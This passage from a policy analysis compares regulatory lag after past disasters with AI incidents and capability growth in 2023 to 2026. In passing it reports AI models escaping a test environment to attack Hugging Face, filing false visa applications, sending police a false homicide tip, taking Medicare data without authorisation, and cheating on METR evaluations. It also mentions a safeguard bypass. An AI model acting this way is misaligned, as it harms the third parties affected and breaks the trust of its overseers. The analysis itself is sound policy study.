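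The table has the same selection bias. Most of its disasters are well known to students of regulation because they led to new rules. Leaving out disasters that didn't makes regulation look faster and more certain than it is, as an invented example shows.

| Invented disaster | Result |
| --- | --- |
| A | Rule after 1 year |
| B | Rule after 2 years |
| C | Rule after 3 years |
| D | Rule after 4 years |
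| E | Rule after 5 years |
| F, G, H and I | No rule after 10 years |

The median lag across all nine disasters is five years, the lag for disaster E, and the average is at least 6.1 years. These figures include disasters F, G, H and I, which have each gone at least ten years without a rule and whose final lags are unknown. Leaving out those four would reduce both the median and the average to three years.

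The same correction applies to the real statutes. Deepwater Horizon never led to a drilling safety law, and Congress has not yet passed a law in response to the Reagan National collision. Counting both as unfinished waits raises the median from 605 days to 674. The true correction is probably much larger, because the table still leaves out disasters that led to so little law that nobody wrote their regulatory history.

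The way the cases were selected also weakens the tests of what makes rules come faster. Because most of the cases are disasters after which Congress passed legislation, a pending bill appears to have a strong effect. To measure that effect, researchers would need a list of disasters compiled without regard to how governments responded, including disasters after which a pending bill did not advance.

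Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, compared records of floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries with changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk between 2007 and 2015. Countries that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not generally improve their policies more than others, and often improved them less.

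This is good evidence against assuming that a disaster normally leads to reform, but it may not fully apply to industrial accidents, because a flood has no manufacturer to blame or license to suspend. Governments also scored their own progress from 1 to 5, and a country that had just suffered a disaster may have judged itself more harshly.

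## Government action after AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

The AI incidents that governments responded to between 2023 and 2026 did far less harm than Bhopal or the Chatsworth crash, but governments responded on a similar timescale. Authorities that already had suitable powers could act within days, while the new laws took seven to twenty months. Congress has still not passed a law on the safety of the most advanced models.

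The table counts each response twice, from the event itself and from the day the authorities or the public learned of it.

| Event | Response | Time from event | Time from recognition | Does it bind companies? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | Italy's order against OpenAI | 10 days | 10 days | Yes |
| Death of a Character.AI user, February 2024 | California's companion-chatbot law signed | 593 days | Just under a year | Yes |
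| Grok image scandal, start of 2026 | EU ban on "nudification" apps applies | About 11 months | About 11 months | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | US order on pre-release review | 56 days | 56 days | No |
| Breach of an Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Australia announces a regulator | 145 days | 46 to 70 days | Not yet |
| False visa applications by an Anthropic model, from May 2026 | White House calls incident reporting "not optional" | About 5 months | 1 day | Probably not |

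### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect immediately, and OpenAI could be fined up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover for disobeying it. OpenAI then blocked Italian users from ChatGPT.

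The Garante could act this quickly because EU privacy law already covered any company that handled Europeans' data. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. Those problems predated the leak, so the leak may have triggered the order without being its main cause.

OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. It had until the end of September to introduce age verification. The easy changes came first, as with reactors after Three Mile Island. The order was effective, but privacy law gave the Garante little authority over other dangers, such as models that help people break into computers.

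### California's companion-chatbot law

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. The case became widely known in October, when his mother sued the company. California state senator Steve Padilla introduced a bill on companion chatbots three months later. In August 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who had died at 16, sued OpenAI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

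The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. If a company knows a user is a child, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, 80 days after the signing. Companies could comply by changing software, whereas railroads and tanker owners had to replace or refit equipment.

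The 593 days from Setzer's death to the signing are close to the 605-day median for statutes in the older cases. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day. It would have kept children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

At the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. The EU responded by banning AI apps for making such images, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban became law on 27 July and applied from 2 December, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Companies that break the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

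The EU ban became law seven months after the scandal, faster than any of the American statutes in the older cases except the one after Chatsworth. Lawmakers added it to a bill already under way, an amendment the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Congress did something similar in 2010, when it put airline safety rules into a bill extending aviation taxes. The EU amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, in some cases by more than a year.

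In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing these images within 48 hours of a complaint. The act does not ban apps that generate such images.

### Voluntary reviews and a binding export order

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave only a small group of companies access to it. The announcement was a warning of possible harm, not an accident. President Trump signed an executive order in response on 2 June, 56 days later.

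The order gives instructions to federal agencies but imposes no duties on AI companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says that the Treasury and two security agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to decide how capable a model must be to qualify for review. The developer of a qualifying model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely. Trump had declined in May to sign a similar draft that allowed 90 days.

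Some officials wanted the reviews to be compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who still had influence, helped secure a voluntary system and a clause stating that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing. Licensing allowed the NRC to get results from a bulletin four days after Three Mile Island. Davis Wright Tremaine thought the government might still use the reviews to pressure companies informally.

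In June, the Commerce Department placed binding export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic said officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find and exploit security flaws. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

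This worked much like the emergency orders in aviation and rail, because an agency used an old power at once and then withdrew the measure. But export law is a poor tool for AI safety because it is meant to control who gets a technology, and a model with weak safeguards can be just as dangerous when an American uses it.

### "Not optional"

In July an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment during an evaluation of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After further incidents involving AI models, Trump signed another executive order in late September and announced an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke that day in favour of working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force,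 a task force led by senior officials.

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, one in May and the rest in August. The department had processed none of them. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The company had discovered the incidents in late September.

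The next day, the task force's leaders wrote that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, printed the full statement and noted that it left enforcement and penalties unclear.

The legal basis was also unclear. The officials cited no statute or regulation, only the government's responsibility for national security and a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but imposing a new duty on private companies normally requires a statute. If the memorandum is the September accord, it is a weak substitute for one. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

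The demand was probably not a binding rule, since no penalty, licence condition or court order backed it. Ignoring it would still have been risky, because one of the task force's leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public, and the June export controls had shown that Washington could take a model off the market. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

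The task force adopted a charter on 15 October that gave it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. It commissioned a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, was to build a system for companies to report breaches, though the government had already called reporting mandatory.

In mid-November the task force changed its approach and advised federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months if they reported critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website. The argument was that fear of punishment stops companies from sharing information. This is reasonable, and airlines had similar worries about their safety data when the FAA wrote its safety management rule. But protection from liability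 works best alongside a penalty for not reporting, and the task force had not announced one. The advice was also not binding, so each agency had to decide whether and when to follow it.

### Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

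The 145 days between the breach and the announcement include the time the government took to learn of the breach and the time it then took to respond. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it learned of the breach only in August, and the story was public by 25 September. The government must therefore have found out 75 to 99 days after the breach, or 52 to 68 percent of the way through the total, and announced a regulator 46 to 70 days later. Much of the delay over thalidomide also came before most Americans had heard of the danger.

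A faster legislature could not have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI took more than six weeks to notice the breach. A law requiring companies to report within 72 hours of discovery, as Australia already requires for some intrusions, would have shortened only the time between the discovery and the call to the Australian government. Better monitoring of AI agents might have saved more time.

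The announcement created no legal duties, and the government expects to start legislating in 2027. The planned regulator would enforce mandatory security standards and could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The government was already calling for tighter regulation before it learned of the breach, so the incident may have affected the content of the law more than its timing.

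It is unclear whether OpenAI's Medicare breach broke any Australian law. OpenAI says the breach was unintentional, and hacking offences generally require intent. To deal with this, a government review suggested a new offence for companies whose models do something harmful that the companies had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, though the one on criminal law was only to "consider options". The Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find qualified people to test the models and investigate incidents, which is a fair question for any country that sets up a regulator to do this work.

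### State laws without a disaster

The main American laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, did not follow a disaster. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first attempt, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed a narrower law, SB 53, exactly a year later. The signing came about 20 months after the first bill was introduced, roughly as long as Congress typically took to pass a law after a disaster.

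California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California first required companies to produce evidence that later laws could use, because regulating too early may entrench bad policies and waiting too long leaves people exposed.

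How much evidence SB 53 produces depends on what companies have to report. Under the law, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The visa applications and the attack on Hugging Face may not have qualified, although they are the sort of early warning a regulator would want. Singer and colleagues think California needs to make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

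New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a third, SB 315, in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Congress may override all three state laws on frontier developers. Soon after the Illinois vote, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three. Supporters of such bills want one national standard. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The states won a similar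 dispute over state law that had helped delay oil spill legislation until the Exxon Valdez spill.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, also without a disaster to prompt it. The proposal contained no specific duties for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers added those duties after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They first applied in August 2025, two years and eight months after the release.

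| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act is in force |
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibitions, such as some kinds of social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine the makers of those models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on nudification apps |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
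| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already under EU safety law (originally August 2027) |

The last of these dates comes more than seven years after the proposal. The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late and partly because governments worried about European competitiveness. Congress extended the railroads' deadline for automatic braking for a similar reason. Companies that prepared for the original EU deadline spent money earlier than their competitors had to.

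The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline to comply. The exemption gives companies a reason to keep old designs, as exemptions did for old power plants, though the incentive is probably weaker for software that they need to update often.

### Proposed emergency powers

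Several American proposals from 2026 would let the government shut down or restrict a dangerous AI model. None is law.

| Proposal | Who could act | When | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Certain emergencies, including loss of control | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | In House committees since 23 July |
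| Senate draft | Federal government | A model is unsafe | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
| California recommendations | State government | An emergency | Released on 18 November |

Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after the Hugging Face attack became public. It would require a way to shut down the most powerful models, and a company that defied a shutdown order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would still have to write rules on which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

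The FRONTIER Act, a later bill by Obernolte and Trahan, is more detailed. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) dates its referral to committee to the same day, but its sponsors had released a draft in June, so the Hugging Face attack explains little of the bill's speed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. Provisional orders would last 45 days and final orders 90 days. The secretary could extend a final order only after a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day.

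These limits avoid a problem with OSHA's emergency standards, which expire after six months even if the danger remains. But the power applies only to a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The visa applications and the Medicare breach fell far below this threshold. The Hugging Face attack might have qualified if officials could show that the model was likely to do much worse, but courts rejected OSHA's asbestos standard and Interior's first drilling moratorium because they found this kind of evidence inadequate.

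The FRONTIER Act would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised measures like the June export controls but leave the government with fewer options if the new procedure failed.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on rulemaking for many of its duties. A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations through notice and comment. That deadline is very optimistic, since the 16 rules GAO studied in 2009 took just over four years on average. The bill does require large developers to publish a safety framework one year after enactment, so slow rulemaking might not delay that duty. It also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than SB 53, counting any loss of control of a model even if nobody got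 hurt. But it would override the state laws on these subjects, and unless Congress lined up the dates, developers could have several months with neither state nor federal duties.

Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, it was unclear whether they could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A separate bipartisan proposal in the House, the SAFE AI Act, was still only an outline when its sponsors announced it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

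In December, AI bills were still in committee and members were already discussing what the next Congress would do, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so sponsors of the FRONTIER and Kill Switch bills would have to reintroduce them.

California may act first. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, and state power to order an immediate shutdown. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Newsom had ordered the work in September, after a series of incidents. He had already signed SB 813, which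 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

The shutdown power still needs a statute. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A bill passed early in 2027 would normally not take effect until January 2028, unless two thirds of each chamber voted to treat it as urgent.

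## Past regulatory lags set against AI release cycles and capability growth

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill, and the tankers it covered had changed little since the accident. AI changes much faster. In a recent 512-day period, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 21 models that each beat its developer's previous best.

### How often companies release better models

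The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates. It lists every model the three companies released between June 2025 and mid-August 2026 that outscored all of that company's earlier models.

| Release date | Company | Model | Days since the company's previous best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
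| 5 June 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June version) | 66 |
| 10 June 2025 | OpenAI | o3-pro | 55 |
| 5 August 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 75 |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 58 |
| 29 September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55 |
| 7 October 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 Pro | 61 |
| 18 November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 166 |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 |
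| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 65 |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3 Codex | 56 |
| 19 February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 |
| 5 March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 28 |
| 16 April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 49 |
| 28 May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 |
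| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 12 |
| 13 August 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 175 |

The median release interval is about 60 days. It is 56 days for both OpenAI and Anthropic and about 130 for Google.

Some of these improvements were tiny. GPT-5 Pro, for example, beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. If only gains of at least two points count, the median interval rises to 112 days.

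The next table shows the number of releases in three periods ending on 13 August 2026. Their lengths match the times from the Washington Post's thalidomide story to the 1962 drug law (87 days), from the Exxon Valdez spill to the Oil Pollution Act (512 days), and from Lehman's failure to Dodd–Frank (674 days).

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87 days | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
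| 512 days | 8 | 8 | 5 | 21 |
| 674 days | 9 | 10 | 7 | 26 |

Companies have kept up this pace since August. By 23 October, the index included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The counts also leave out models not released to the public, such as Claude Mythos Preview.

### The length of tasks AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of how much better the models are getting, which release counts don't show. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to how long the professionals took. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance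 of success.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

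The doubling time depends on the starting year. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that a correction in March changed the estimate from 2023 onwards to 129 days (95 percent confidence interval 104 to 158). Four months is therefore a reasonable figure for the recent pace and seven months for the longer trend.

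METR is finding it harder to measure the newest models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, so it considers any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 17 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR also had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

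Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which METR trusted: 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that affects every model equally cancels out when calculating growth.

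However, the same proportional increase in task length does not always reflect the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because they have clear instructions and a computer can check the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker at judgement. When METR asked models to design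 new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) thinks the METR trend is badly misleading about real work. Naam used ECI scores to extend METR's results to newer models and got a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. Figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal research imply time horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively. Part of this gap probably comes from the conversion from ECI scores, since METR's 80 percent figure for Mythos Preview was only about three hours. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts. If that continues, time horizons for practical work will take longer than four months to double.

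Other evidence suggests that capability growth has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and found capabilities improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Epoch's scores do fit the finding, since Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 a year from then until June 2026.

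### The capabilities index and paid work

The highest ECI score across all companies has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Because the growth is linear, the score has no doubling time, and a score of 160 does not mean twice the ability of a score of 80. At that rate, the top score would rise by about 20 points during a 512-day lag, roughly the gap between OpenAI's o1 of December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 of June 2026. During a 674-day lag it would rise by 26 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

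A single score hides differences between skills. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A regulator worried about hacking would need the software score, or preferably a test of hacking itself.

A high score also does not mean that a model can do a job. Epoch gave six models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. According to Hong (2026), none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

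The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI models complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best model scored 2.5 percent in October 2025, according to *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is about four doublings in 13 months, but the score can double only once more because it is capped at 100 percent. The latest figure also depends heavily on one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21 percent in Anthropic's table.

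None of these measures shows how much harm a model could do. A model can become much better at programming without becoming more dangerous, and a small improvement in one skill, such as finding security flaws, could make it much more dangerous.

### Growth during a regulatory lag

A capability that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) over a lag of *L* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows about 19-fold over a 17-month lag (2^4.25).

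| Lag | Past example | Growth if *D* is 4 months | Growth if *D* is 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 87 days | Post story to the 1962 drug law | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 17 months | Exxon Valdez to the Oil Pollution Act | 19-fold | 5-fold |
| 22 months | Lehman's failure to Dodd–Frank | 45-fold | 9-fold |
| 87 months | Bhopal to OSHA's process safety rule | 3.5 million-fold | 5,500-fold |

Suppose a model that can do 16-hour tasks causes a disaster, and Congress takes 17 months to respond. By then the best models could do tasks that take a person about seven and a half working weeks if the length of tasks they can do doubles every four months, or about two working weeks if it doubles every seven.

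The results are very sensitive to the doubling time. Using METR's confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, growth over the Dodd–Frank lag could range from 19-fold to 89-fold. If progress sped up enough to halve the doubling time, the growth factor would be squared, so 19-fold growth would become about 360-fold.

The calculation is meaningless for the 87-month lag after Bhopal. Over that period, 16-hour tasks would grow to tasks that take one person about 28,000 years with a four-month doubling time, or about 44 years with a seven-month one. Nobody could time people on tasks of either length. The two results differ by a factor of 640, so the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed doubling time. METR's four-month trend covers only a few years of data, too few to justify extending it for seven more. The formula is useful for lags of up to about two years, but not for the 14 and a half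 years that full compliance has typically taken.

### Would the rules be out of date?

Pessimists argue that a law written after an AI disaster would regulate models that companies had already replaced. Lawmakers had a similar problem with the EU's AI Act and had to extend its first draft after ChatGPT appeared.

The usual reply is that many useful rules do not depend on what a model can do. A company can report incidents, pay for damage or apply for a licence whichever model it is selling. History mostly supports this. The Oil Pollution Act's liability rules applied to any spill after the day it was signed, whatever the ship's design. The NRC's power over reactor licences dated from 1954, and the agency could still use it in 1979 to address problems that Congress had not foreseen. California signed its companion-chatbot law 593 days after Sewell Setzer's death. Companies had released many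 new models by then, but the law's duties suited those models just as well.

These rules can still fail in other ways. A reporting law may not cover early warning incidents that hurt nobody, as with California's SB 53. Liability is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth.

Licensing also requires a regulator that can judge each new model before the next one replaces it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and its list in May 2026 had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. An agency with more staff and legal access to the models could do better, but it would still have to keep writing harder tests. The NRC had a much easier job because the reactors it licensed stayed in use for decades.

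### Models that nobody can recall

Most leading American models are hosted on computers their developers control, so a developer can change or withdraw a model for everyone at once. This makes emergency orders easy to carry out. OpenAI blocked Italian users soon after the Garante's order in 2023, and Anthropic cut off Fable 5 after the Commerce Department imposed export controls in June 2026. Permanent rules can also take effect quickly when companies only need to change software, as with California's chatbot law.

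Only a few companies make the most capable models, which also helps because an agency can reach all of them in a day. In past cases, though, having few companies to regulate did little to speed up final rules. Fast orders came from agencies that already had the power to issue them, and no American agency has a general power to stop a dangerous AI model.

Open-weight models are harder to regulate. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and once a company publishes them, anyone can download a copy and run it without the company's help. The government can order the company to stop distributing the weights, but it can't retrieve the copies. Some of the drugs and equipment in the historical cases were also hard to track down, but people couldn't copy them for free.

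Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. The median statute in the historical cases took 20 months. If the gap stays the same and Congress takes that long to respond to a hosted model that is dangerously good at hacking, people will probably have been able to download an equally capable model for about a year by the time the law passes. Of the American statutes in those cases, only the one after Chatsworth would clearly have come in time, though the 1962 drug law would have too if the count starts with the Post story. Emergency orders took a median of nine days, so one would usually have been fast enough, and it could give software companies several months to fix flaws before open-weight models caught up.

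### A first disaster that is too large

Governments can learn from early accidents only if those accidents are small enough to survive. Pessimists worry that the first serious AI disaster could be so large that governments could not recover from it or regain control of the system that caused it. Past disasters can't resolve this concern, because every one in the comparison left a working government to write the rules. They do give little reason to expect a faster response to a larger disaster. Bhopal killed thousands of people and Chatsworth killed 25, but Congress responded to Chatsworth twenty times as fast.

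Another objection, from some people campaigning for a pause in AI development, is that the public might not recognise an AI disaster when it happened. If an AI system running hospital equipment began killing patients, hospitals might blame power cuts or faulty updates, and most people could have lost interest before investigators found the cause. These campaigners conclude that advocates have to explain the danger beforehand rather than rely on an accident to make it clear.

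Several past cases support this view, including New Zealand's leaky buildings and thalidomide, which the American press largely ignored at first. Obvious accidents are easier to recognise, but governments have sometimes still waited for a second one before acting. The FAA did so before grounding the 737 MAX, as did OSHA before proposing its process safety rule. If AI regulation also takes two disasters, the second could involve a much more capable model.

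The strongest evidence against this pessimism is that the EU and California have already passed AI laws without a disaster to prompt them, though Congress has not yet passed one on the safety of the most advanced models.

### Preparing for the next crisis

In the Chatham House report *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now, because the United States does not want to constrain its own industry and China will not let outsiders inspect its companies' models. They expect a crisis to weaken this resistance briefly, so they want governments to have treaty texts ready to adopt quickly. They also recommend that governments agree in advance on which AI risks are unacceptable, give their AI safety institutes a formal role in an emergency, and develop ways to shut a model down.

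The historical cases support the advice about drafts, since the three fastest statutes and the Chernobyl conventions all built on earlier work. But several disasters passed before the oil spill bill became law, and the Chernobyl conventions covered only warnings and assistance. Countries would find it much harder to agree on limits to AI development, even with a text ready. A draft also shortens only the first part of the process, as the railroads' slow installation of automatic brakes showed.

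Wilkinson and colleagues also want governments to set the conditions for emergency action in advance, so that officials don't have to argue about them during a crisis. Past requirements that took effect automatically, such as retirement ages for tankers, worked fairly well. But Congress lifted the automatic ban on approving two new Boeing models. An automatic shutdown of a popular AI model would be at least as expensive, so its developer would have good reason to seek to have it lifted too.

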